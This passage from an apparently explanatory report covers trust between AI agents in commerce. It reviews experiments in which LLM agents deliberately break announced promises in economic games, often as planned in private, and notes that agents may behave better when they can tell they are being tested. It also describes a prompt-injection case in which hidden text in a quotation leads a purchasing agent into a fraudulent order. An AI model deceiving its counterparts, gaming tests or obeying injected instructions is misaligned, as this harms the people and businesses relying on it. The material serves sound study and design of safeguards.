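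GPT-5.1 then rated the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. About half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises without expressing awareness that they are doing so. But by their scores, such explanations were the majority for only four of the nine models. The share was 89% for GPT-5-nano and 21% for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote openly about breaking a promise, noting in one case that there was "no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

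An explanation that doesn't mention the promise is weak evidence that the model overlooked it, since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. Explanations can also contradict the model's behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-30B gave reasons for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded choice was to catch five.

Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This doesn't follow, because an agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep.

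### Promises that the agents wrote

In a second experiment in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents make their own announcements. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it would do and announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. After seeing the results, they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings went into the next round's prompts.

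The researchers ran every setting 20 times. The table shows how often agents broke their promises when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of those cases in which the agent's private plan already included breaking the promise.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
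| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

How often each model broke its promises varied from game to game. Llama broke almost every promise in El Farol and one in ten in the Tragedy of the Commons. Claude broke none in the Weakest Link, where all five agents do best by promising full effort and delivering it. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent's rate of broken promises on one kind of job will hold for another.

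The agents' plans suggest that many broken promises were deliberate, but less consistently than the paper's introduction states. The introduction gives a planned share above 96% for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, whereas the detailed results give 32%. The prompts may also have raised the planned shares, because each agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would announce, and then saw its plan again just before acting. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the choice.

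Some rates of promise-breaking changed greatly over the ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5% in Public Goods but rose from 10% to 33% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its promises in every round, so a one-round test would have made it look similar to Claude.

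Agents that became more honest did not always become more cooperative. By the last round of Public Goods, GPT-5.2 agents broke only 5% of their promises and Claude agents only 8%. The GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 on average, which implies that they contributed almost nothing. They had mostly stopped promising contributions they would not make. The Claude agents earned 6.07 on average, which implies that they contributed about two tokens each.

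### How broken promises produced cooperation

The Diner's Dilemma is the opposite case. With five diners, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of that, or 1.2. Each diner therefore gains 3.8 by switching, whatever the others do.

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their promises at almost the same rate in this game, but the Llama agents did so by behaving better than they had announced. They announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each, while the GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each.

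The experiment counts any mismatch as a broken promise, which would include a translation promised for Friday that arrives two days early. A buyer should count only the mismatches that leave it worse off than if the promise had been kept.

The Llama agents' ratings of one another had the same weakness, averaging 1.07 out of 5 even though the agents cooperated almost perfectly. The prompt defined a 5 as an agent that reliably follows through, so the ratings measured whether agents' actions matched their words, not whether anyone benefited.

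### Mixing models

The researchers also mixed models within a group. One Llama agent grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's results worse. When Claude and GPT-5.2 were grouped together, both ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2.00. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing that they would order it. Their ratings of one another rose to about 4, but their earnings did not improve.

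Shi and colleagues explain the gaps by arguing that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their other results fit this explanation poorly. When all five agents ran on Llama, they heard one another announce the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which agents would be unlikely to do if they believed the announcements. And when two Llama agents dined with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 *more* than the others, a result the paper doesn't discuss.

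The size of the gaps also depended on the game. The paper describes the gaps in El Farol as minimal, but its detailed results show a single Claude agent earning 7.40 among four Llama agents that earned 0.04 each. The Claude agent could probably have the bar to itself without reducing the Llama agents' earnings, because Llama agents in all-Llama groups announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home.

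The results of single-model groups did not predict those of mixed groups, so a marketplace with agents from many companies would have to test the combinations that actually occur.

Neither experiment shows how often agents break promises in real trade. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff and attached no penalty to breaking a promise. A translation firm might give its agent very different instructions, and a client could complain or not return. The games have exact payoffs and a few possible moves, while a translator can fail in many ways that are hard to measure. Developers have released newer models since. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates from the repeated games as estimates for deployed systems.

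### A test for a deployed agent

A company that deploys an agent, or a marketplace that lists it, can adapt these experiments to the agent's actual work. For the translation agent, the test could run as follows.

1. Write the job in the seven terms used earlier, and decide in advance what counts as a shortfall. Record early or unusually good deliveries separately.
2. Run the agent with the model version, instructions and tools that customers will get, and let it write its own promise.
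3. Vary the reward for cheating. For example, give the agent a budget for checking its translation. In half the jobs, let it keep whatever it doesn't spend, and in the other half, take back the remainder.
4. Run some jobs without asking for a promise, to see whether making one changes the result.
5. Use many different manuals, and repeat some of them. Include runs of several jobs with the same client, and clients that run on different models.
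6. Give the finished translations to a reviewer who doesn't know which jobs rewarded cheating and hasn't seen the agent's reasoning.

Varying the reward for skipping the checks helps distinguish an agent that won't keep its promises from one that can't. Suppose the agent keeps 19 of 20 promises when it gains nothing by skipping the checks, but 8 of 20 when skipping them lets it keep the money. It can evidently do the work, so the company should change its incentives or instructions. If it keeps 8 of 20 in both cases, it probably needs a better model or easier jobs.

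Likewise, if the translations are equally good with and without a promise, the promise has no effect on the agent's conduct, though the buyer can still rely on the test results.

The number of test jobs needed depends on the buyer's threshold. A provider that kept only 62.5% of its promises would keep seven in a row less than 5% of the time, so seven successes out of seven are reasonable evidence that an agent is good enough for the product manual. The safety manual has a threshold of 87%, so equally strong evidence would take 22 successes in a row. If the agent kept 80 promises out of 100, the tester could be about 95% confident that its true rate was above 72%, which is enough for the product manual but not for the safety manual. These figures assume that the test jobs resemble the buyer's job and that each provides separate evidence. Five runs of the same manual would not meet the second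 assumption.

Running the models can be cheap. The repeated games took about 504,000 calls to the three models and cost an estimated $1,685, or roughly $13 for each combination of game and group. A translation test would cost more because someone has to review the results.

An agent might behave better if it can tell it is being tested. The tester can make test jobs harder to recognize by placing them among ordinary orders, as shops do with mystery customers. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions, because the old result may no longer apply. A buyer that relies on a published result must check that the agent offering to do the job is the one that passed.

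## Checking who gave an agent its authority

Sellers also need to know whom they are dealing with. Suppose a purchasing agent orders a translation in the exporter's name and pays the fee of 10 in advance. If the exporter never authorised the order, it may get the money back after the translation agent has spent 6 on the work. Let q be the probability that the payment stands. The translation agent can expect to earn 10q − 6, so it should accept only if q is above 0.6. It is the relying agent in this decision, and it can raise q by checking where the purchasing agent got its authority.

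### Identification, authentication, authorisation and delegation

An agent identifies itself when it states which agent it is, for example "purchasing agent 17 at the exporter". Any program can make that claim, so authentication checks whether it is true, usually by requiring the agent to prove that it holds a secret key that only agent 17 should have. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as order translations but not laptops. Delegation is the step in which the exporter gives the agent that authority.

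Agent 17 could prove its identity and still have no authority to buy anything. Flanagan points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that a seller can also establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. A cinema ticket works this way, since the usher only needs to know that the ticket is genuine.

Even the question of which agent is acting has more than one answer. Flanagan describes a November 2026 discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants noted that people often confuse a program's identity with that of one running copy. If a thousand companies use the same purchasing program, the seller can't tell from the program's name whose copy is ordering. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for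 private records, which might come from the authorised user, that user's agent, or an untrusted program imitating the agent.

### What a credential contains

A credential involves an issuer that signs it (here, the exporter), a holder that presents it (the purchasing agent) and a verifier that checks it (the translation agent).

The exporter signs with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the owner of the private key signed this exact text, so changing a limit of 500 to 5,000 would make the signature invalid. The signature doesn't show that the key belongs to the exporter, so the seller has to learn that from another source, such as the exporter's website or earlier dealings.

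Two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) address this. The first, decentralised identifiers, defines identifiers that lead to a document listing the owner's public keys. In many versions, the owner can replace a lost key without changing the identifier. Creating an identifier doesn't require a central registry's permission, so a fraudster can create one and claim to be the exporter. The second standard, verifiable credentials, is a common format for signed statements. A commercial register could use it to certify that a particular identifier belongs to the exporter. The seller then has to trust the register instead of the exporter's own claim.

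The credential also needs limits. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample record for a shopping agent, in a format that Kroehl's company promotes. The agent may place orders at one shop but may not open the shop's administration pages or pass its authority on. The record forbids anything it doesn't expressly allow. It expires after three months and includes an address where a verifier can check whether the issuer has revoked it. It caps the amount of each transaction and allows 20 transactions an hour between 08:00 and 20:00, but it doesn't limit total spending, so the agent could spend 240 times the cap in a day. An exporter that wants to risk no more than 500 has to set 500 as the limit on total spending.

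Finally, the seller needs to know that the agent presenting the credential is its rightful holder. Many web services use bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. A thief who copied one from a log file could spend the exporter's money. To prevent this, the credential can name the holder's public key. The seller sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. The thief can't do this with only a copy of the credential, and a signature recorded earlier won't match the new number.

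### Delegated tokens

Web services already handle a simple kind of delegation through a standard called OAuth 2.0. For example, a traveller might want a calendar service to read an itinerary held by an airline. The traveller logs in with the airline and approves the request. The calendar service then gets a token that lets it read itineraries for a limited time, without receiving the traveller's password.

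South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it, to cover AI agents. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token, which an identity provider such as Google signs, describes the person.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations.
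- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check for revocation.

A service that verifies all three tokens knows which person authorised which agent to do what. The first is the token people already use to log in to one website with an account from another. The third is the new one.

Verifiable credentials could carry the same information. They don't depend on a single identity provider, and they let the holder reveal only the facts a job requires. But developers already have well-tested OAuth software for renewing and revoking tokens, and would have to rebuild much of it for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect the most practical systems to combine the two.

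### A grant of 500 and a grant of 50

On Monday the exporter lets its purchasing agent spend 500 on translation until Friday. The purchasing agent passes part of this authority to a sub-agent that handles manuals.

| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Exporter | Purchasing agent |
| Holder | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent |
| Purpose | Translation | Translation of manuals |
| Total limit | 500 | 50 |
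| Expiry | Friday 18:00 | Wednesday 18:00 |
| May the holder pass it on? | Yes, once | No |

On Tuesday the sub-agent orders a manual from the translation agent for 10 and presents both grants. The translation agent makes these checks:

1. The exporter's public key verifies the signature on the first grant, and the seller has separate evidence that the key is the exporter's.
2. The first grant names the purchasing agent's key, and this key verifies the signature on the second grant.
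3. The sub-agent signs a fresh random number with the key named in the second grant.
4. The first grant allows the purchasing agent to pass authority on.
5. Both grants cover the translation of a manual.
6. The fee of 10 fits within what is left of the 50 and of the 500.
7. Neither grant has expired.
8. The exporter has not revoked the first grant, and the purchasing agent has not revoked the second.

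If the seller looked only at the second grant, it would learn that one program had let another spend 50, but not whose money it was.

The sub-agent may do only what both grants allow. If A₁ is the set of purchases the first grant permits and A₂ the set the second permits, the sub-agent's authority is A₁ ∩ A₂, which is never larger than A₁. Its spending limit is therefore the smaller of 500 and 50. If the purchasing agent had written 800 in the second grant, the limit would have been 500, though a strict verifier might reject such a grant. Without the rule that both grants must allow a purchase, the purchasing agent could escape its own limit by granting 800 to a sub-agent it controlled.

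A company can enforce the rule internally if one server issues all its tokens, but a seller at another company can't see how that server is set up. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), which is a proposal and not an adopted standard, notes that with existing bearer tokens, outsiders often can't verify that a later step stayed within the limits of an earlier one. Showing the seller both signed grants solves this, but also reveals how much the exporter has set aside for translation.

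Narrowing each grant doesn't limit their total. The purchasing agent could give 50 to each of 20 sub-agents, which together could spend 1,000. A single sub-agent could also present its grant of 50 to several sellers at once. Sellers that knew only of their own orders wouldn't notice the overspending, so the sixth check needs a shared count. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money against both the transaction limit and the total before issuing a single-use credential. Checking the balance and reserving the money must happen in one step. Otherwise two sellers could both see that 10 was left and each accept an order for that amount. The drawback is that a server must be online for every purchase and can track them all.

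Spending limits are easy to compare because they are numbers. South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving limits in ordinary language restate them as precise rules. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it will read only the amounts and vendor names in one dataset, and the first agent or its user approves this interpretation. Burgess's test for a promise works in much the same way, by translating the promise into the other agent's language and back.

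### After the exporter revokes the first grant

By 10:00 on Wednesday the sub-agent has spent 30. The exporter finds a fault in the purchasing agent and revokes the first grant. The second grant still has a valid signature, 20 left to spend and eight hours to run, but it has no effect because it depended on authority the purchasing agent no longer has. The same is true of every other grant the purchasing agent made. If the fault had been in the sub-agent alone, the purchasing agent could have revoked the second grant and left the others in force.

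The seller will notice the revocation only if it checks both grants. Even then, a seller that last checked at 09:45 and relies on the answer for an hour will keep accepting orders until 10:45. Shorter grants reduce this delay. A ten-minute grant can still be used for at most ten minutes after a revocation, but the agent has to renew it six times an hour.

The seller must also decide what to do when it can't reach the server that lists revocations. Kroehl's system refuses the credential in that case, so a fault in the server can stop honest trade. A seller that accepts orders anyway gives the holder of a revoked grant a reason to attack the server. The seller might take that risk for an order of 10.

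Revocation doesn't undo the purchases worth 30, and the exporter may still be liable for later ones. The legal doctrine of apparent authority can make a principal liable for an act that a third party reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform. South and colleagues explain that this spares traders from investigating every agent they meet, but consider it uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI. Verifiable grants would reduce the need to rely on appearances. They might also make it harder for a seller to call a mistaken belief reasonable after skipping a check that would have taken a second.

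### The confused deputy

An agent with valid authority can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described an early case involving a compiler, which he called a confused deputy. The compiler, a program that turns source code into a working program, had permission to write files in a directory where the computer's operators also kept their billing records. A customer who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

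The same thing could happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose a supplier sends it a quotation with hidden text telling any AI program that reads it to order an "express translation" for 450 from a second company. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, its order has the right signature, falls within the purpose and the limit, and arrives before Friday. The order passes every check on the grant because the agent does have the authority it is using.

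Narrow grants reduce the damage. If the sub-agent had read the quotation instead, the exporter could have lost no more than 50. South and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software enforce precise limits on what an agent can reach, since those limits hold even when someone has tricked the language model. A user can describe the limits in plain words, have a model convert them into rules, and review the result. But an attacker might corrupt the conversion, and the user might miss an error. People who are asked to approve each risky step also tend to grant permission without reading when the requests come too often.

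A signed payment mandate can fix the details of a purchase in advance. According to *Provable Authority*, the user's authorisation in Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a signed mandate containing a hash of the transaction, which is a short code computed from its contents. In practice, any change to the transaction changes the hash. If the exporter's manager has signed a mandate to pay the translation firm 10 for version 3 of the manual, nobody can use it to pay another company 450. Other researchers have proposed making each mandate usable only once, so that an attacker can't repeat a genuine payment.

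How much protection this gives depends on what the manager signs. A mandate for "up to 500 on translation until Friday" lets the agent choose the payee, so it also permits the fraudulent order. The manager could approve every payee and amount, but would then be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to take over. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent pay known suppliers freely and require approval for the first order from a new one.

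Long chains of delegation make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if an agent carries out any request that breaks no clear rule, it will pass a harmful instruction on to the next agent. They want agents to stop and question a request that is technically permitted but doesn't fit the context, such as an express order when the deadline is a month away.

### Standards after the November meeting

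A group of security researchers proposed the Agent Name Service in 2025 as a way to verify an agent's identity. It is modelled on the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. An agent registers a name that includes its provider, capability and version, and a certificate ties the name to a public key. A buyer could use the service to find a translation agent and confirm that it had reached the registered one. The capability in the name is still the provider's claim, and the name does not authorise the agent to sign a particular contract.

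In April 2026, the identity company Vouched demonstrated a framework for delegation credentials and audit trails at a W3C community group, according to the W3C minutes *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). According to the same minutes, the group bans non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message comes from a person.

The IETF's work was still at an early stage after its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Its OAuth group and its group for identifying software that runs across several systems held a joint session on what an OAuth identifier identifies. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

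Work on tracing what agents have done is even less advanced. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT "Birds of a Feather" session took place in November. The IETF commonly uses such sessions to explore whether a subject needs a working group. Kühlewind and her co-proposer had written in an email to the OAuth group that the auditing work would probably depend on that group's work on delegation.

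One gap in the proposal is steps that don't use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which an agent uses a browser cookie or an API key (a password for programs). If the sub-agent logged in to a translation marketplace with an API key, the seller would see a valid login but neither of the two grants.

### Companies that turn agents away

A business may refuse an agent even if its principal authorised it, because the principal's promise to stand by what the agent does doesn't commit the business to accept it. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Automated agents now need written permission to use the airline's website or app, even if the traveller has given them a password, according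 to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. United reserves the right to cancel bookings that break the rule and had no agreements with outside agents when it announced the ban, as Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*.

Better credentials would address some of United's objections. The airline told CBS News that sharing account details with an assistant could lead to unwanted purchases or use of frequent-flyer miles. This is a good argument against sharing passwords, which let the assistant do everything the traveller can. A token that allowed one booking under a set price would carry much less risk.

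United also objects to automated check-in because passengers must confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items, such as explosives. An assistant that hasn't seen the bag can't vouch for its contents, whatever its credential allows. United has a commercial objection too, which a credential wouldn't address. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said "I don't want to create another middleman", according to Travel Noire, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

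Shaikh reports in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* that Bastian, Delta's chief executive, told Bloomberg the airline can recognise agents and will answer their questions about fares. For other actions, he said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Delta will let Lisa do only what it knows she wants, such as checking in. A signed grant of authority from Lisa would be one way for Delta to know what she wants.

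Other companies are also divided. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts a month before United's ban, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Southwest lets ChatGPT users search for flights but sends them to its own website to pay, so the agent needs no authority to buy. United and Delta report few agents so far, and their policies may change if the numbers grow.

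### What the issuer vouches for

An agent can promise only its own behaviour, so the exporter can't promise that its purchasing agent will order sensibly. By signing the first grant, the exporter promises to honour orders for translation up to 500. Likewise, a translation firm that gives its agent a credential promises to honour the contracts the agent signs, but doesn't promise that the agent's German is good.

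An agent with every permission it needs may still be incompetent. In August 2026 a Delta customer asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. It told her that the return was still booked, but her refund record showed that both flights had been cancelled, according to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026). This is one customer's account, supported by the receipt she posted. Delta had given the assistant the power to cancel trips, and nobody had tricked it or stolen its credentials.

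A credential can describe an agent's competence. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that can't process video but logs in with a doctor's full access. Its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that the agent didn't use all the information. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the patient portal could have asked a person to review the recording. A verifier that uses such a list relies on whoever wrote it. A tester who signs "this agent kept 80 promises out of 100" vouches only for the test result and doesn't guarantee the agent's next job.

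The agent may also have changed since its credential was issued. A credential usually names a key, and a firm can replace the model or instructions behind the agent while keeping the same key. A signed test result should therefore specify which model version and instructions it covers.

A credential that gives the buyer of a translation someone to sue also changes the payoffs. Suppose the buyer could recover the fee of 10 in half the cases where the work was worthless. Its average loss on a failed job would fall from 10 to 5, and its threshold for trust from 0.625 to about 0.45. The provider's average profit from cheating would fall from 9 to 4, the same as its profit from honest work. But few exporters would go to court over a fee of 10, so this works better for large contracts or where a marketplace settles disputes cheaply.

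The law is fairly clear about who is responsible for what a program does. A model law that almost every US state has adopted treats an electronic agent as "a tool of the person" using it, as Liu notes in *The Civilization Framework* (2026). A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Liu argues that the facts are harder to establish than the rules when several agents have contributed to the outcome. Signed grants of authority would at least show who authorised whom.

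### Accountability and privacy

A more complete record makes it easier to assign blame. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is meant to let an investigator reconstruct the chain from what the user intended to what the agents did. According to Kroehl, Singapore's governance framework of January 2026 calls for an audit trail showing which agent acted under whose authority. For an exporter buying translations, keeping such a record adds little to good bookkeeping.

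Private individuals are a different case, because the instructions they give an agent can reveal much more about them than a visit to a website. Flanagan imagines a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. No company involved needs all of this information. But if the traveller's agents use the same identifier everywhere, the companies could combine their records and learn all of it.

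Checking an agent's authority can reveal what its user is doing. South and colleagues point out that an identity provider which handles every login can track a person's agents from one service to the next. The operator of the server that lists revocations can also see who is buying from whom if sellers query it for each order. Sellers could prevent this by downloading the full list of revoked grants once an hour instead, but a revoked grant might then work for up to another hour.

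A seller often doesn't need to know the buyer's name. For a translation costing 10, a bank's signed statement that it will cover the holder's orders up to 50 would be enough. If a dispute arose, a court could require the bank to identify its customer. This keeps someone accountable without telling every seller who the buyer is, though customers would have to trust the bank not to reveal their names too readily. When the text is a safety manual, a bad translation could injure people and the damages might be far more than any guarantee covers, so the buyer has good reason to insist on knowing which firm is translating it. It seems sensible to ask for proof of authority as a rule, and for a name only when the possible loss exceeds what someone else has guaranteed.

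South and colleagues mention that agents can also limit tracking by using a different identifier with each company, though this makes the system more complex. A translation agent could still recognise a returning customer and refuse one that had cheated it, but it couldn't warn other translators, because they would know that customer by a different identifier.

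## Working out when repeated dealings make honesty pay

A buyer that recognises a provider can refuse to hire it again. In the translation job, cheating brings the provider 9 instead of 4, so the threat deters cheating only if the provider would lose at least 5 in later business. That loss depends on how many more jobs the provider can expect and on who hears about the breach.

### One client, many manuals

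Suppose the exporter pays 10 in advance for each manual, and after each job it needs another with probability d. It keeps hiring the same provider until the provider sends a worthless text, and then never hires it again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. It is a strict form of direct reciprocity, in which each party treats the other according to how the other has treated it.

An honest provider earns 4 on this job, 4 on the next one with probability d, 4 on the one after that with probability d², and so on. Its expected total is

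4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4/(1 − d).

A provider that cheats now earns 9 and gets no more orders. Honesty therefore pays if

4/(1 − d) ≥ 9,

which simplifies to d ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. The average number of jobs, including the current one, is 1/(1 − d), so the provider has to expect at least 2.25 jobs.

The provider may also value later money less than money today. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another order, but the provider is short of cash and values next month's profit at 60% of the same sum now. The effective d is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the provider will cheat.

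A higher fee can help keep a provider honest when more jobs may follow, but not in a single job. At a fee of 14, each future job is worth 8 to the provider and cheating brings only 5 extra, so d needs to be only 5/13, or about 0.38. The exporter would gain 2 per manual instead of 6, so it should offer this fee only if d is too low for a fee of 10 to keep the provider honest. If the exporter instead bargains the fee down to 7, the honest profit is 1 and d has to be at least 5/6.

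The provider's future business also limits how much a buyer can safely entrust to it. At d = 0.9, the provider expects later profits of 4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36. It will work honestly on any job where cheating would bring less than 36 extra, but it will cheat on a large order where cheating would bring 500 extra.

### When only some buyers hear of a breach

Many buyers on a marketplace will use a translator only once. Its future business then comes from other buyers, so d becomes the probability of another job from anyone, and the threat works only if those buyers hear about the breach. (Assume for now that the provider can't return under a new name.)

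Suppose a breach becomes known to everyone with probability q, and otherwise nobody hears of it. A provider that cheats once and is honest thereafter gains 5 now and loses its later profits, 4d/(1 − d), with probability q. Honesty pays if

q × 4d/(1 − d) ≥ 5, or d ≥ 5/(5 + 4q).

At q = 0.5, d has to be at least 0.71. The threshold is the same for a provider that plans to cheat on every job until the news gets out.

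News of a breach can also reach buyers one at a time. Suppose each breach stays on a public record forever, but each later buyer checks the record only with probability q. After the provider's first breach, buyers who check will refuse it whatever it does, so it might as well cheat the ones who don't. It is therefore no longer realistic to assume that the provider will be honest after a breach. It will earn 9(1 − q) per later job on average, and honesty pays from the start only if d × q ≥ 5/9.

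| q | Lowest d if everyone hears with probability q, or nobody does | Lowest d if each later buyer checks with probability q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | No d is high enough |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | No d is high enough |

If only half of all buyers check a provider's record, no amount of future business will keep a purely profit-seeking provider honest. A marketplace could fix this by showing the record to every buyer before they pay. It could also let providers clear their records through good work. This would give a provider with one breach a reason not to commit another, but it would also reduce how much a provider loses from its first breach.

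### A known last job

Suppose the exporter needs exactly ten manuals, and both sides know it. On the tenth job the provider has no future orders to lose, so it will cheat. The exporter foresees this and doesn't hire it for that job. The ninth job is then the last, so the same reasoning rules it out, then the eighth, and so on back to the first, and the exporter never hires the provider.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a similar result for strangers who can help one another. If everyone knows how many rounds there will be, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody ever helps, even if everyone can see everything that happens. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no agent can improve on by changing its own. Zhu and colleagues use a strict version, in which this must hold at every point in the game.)

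The argument depends on the exporter being certain that the provider cares only about profit. If there are two jobs and the exporter believes with probability 0.7 that the provider is always honest, a profit-seeking provider can do the first job well. The exporter then learns nothing about which kind of provider it has, so its belief stays at 0.7, above its threshold of 0.625, and it hires the provider again. The provider cheats on the second job and earns 4 + 9 = 13 in total, compared with 9 for cheating on the first. Even a small number of jobs can therefore produce some honest work, but good work on early jobs is no evidence that the provider will do the last one honestly.

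The exporter can avoid the problem by not saying which manual is the last, or by paying for the last one only after a review. But the exporter may not know which manual is the last. If the translation firm plans to switch off its agent in December, for example, only the firm knows which jobs will be the last.

### Mistakes and strict punishment

Suppose software faults ruin 5% of an honest provider's translations, and the exporter can't tell a fault from cheating. If d is 0.9, the relationship would last ten jobs on average without faults. Under a grim trigger, it survives each job with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and lasts only 6.9 jobs on average. The provider still does best by being honest, because 0.855 is above 5/9, so whenever the exporter dismisses the provider, it does so because of a software fault and not cheating.

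A milder threat would be enough. Suppose the exporter rolls a die after each failure and leaves only on a six. The relationship then lasts about 9.3 jobs. A provider that cheats once gains 5 but loses about 5.3 in later profits on average, so it stays honest. But if d were 0.88 instead of 0.9, cheating would cost the provider only 4.4, and it would cheat. An exporter that isn't sure how much the provider values its future orders should therefore leave with a probability higher than one in six after each failure.

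Tit-for-tat is less severe than the grim trigger. It starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last. It did particularly well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but it can turn one accident into repeated retaliation. The two firms that translate for each other each gain 10 per round if both are honest, while a firm that cheats an honest partner gains 15 and the partner loses 6. If one firm's delivery fails by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns. Each firm then averages 4.5 per round instead of 10 until another accident breaks the pattern. The retaliation would end sooner if a firm sometimes let a failure pass.

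### Bad equilibria

When d is at least 5/9, a provider's promise to do honest work becomes self-committing. But honest trade is only one of many equilibria. The folk theorems of game theory show that repeated dealings can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each party better off than it could ensure on its own, provided further dealings are likely enough.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that covers several ways of supporting cooperation. The proof starts from an equilibrium of the one-off game, such as mutual cheating, and any outcome that every player prefers to it. If the players repeat the game and another round is likely enough, they can reach the better outcome in equilibrium by threatening to go back to cheating. Bad outcomes are still possible, because everyone cheating in every round also remains an equilibrium.

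In the translation example, the exporter might never hire the provider because it expects a worthless text, and the provider would send one if hired because it expects no second order. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan, although both would prefer honest trade.

An equilibrium can also be lopsided. The provider could do three manuals well, send a worthless text for every fourth, and warn that it will never do honest work again if the exporter objects. Over four jobs the exporter gains 3 × 6 − 10 = 8, or 2 per job, which is better than nothing. If the exporter has no other translator and d is close enough to 1, it will accept this.

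Outsiders may suffer as well. Two translation agents that meet in every auction could keep their prices high by threatening each other with a price war. Tewolde and colleagues warn that such cooperation, which economists call collusion, can make society as a whole worse off.

### Helping someone you will never meet again

Biologists and mathematicians have studied cooperation between strangers with a simpler model, the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. The donor can gain only through indirect reciprocity, in which its help makes third parties more willing to help it later.

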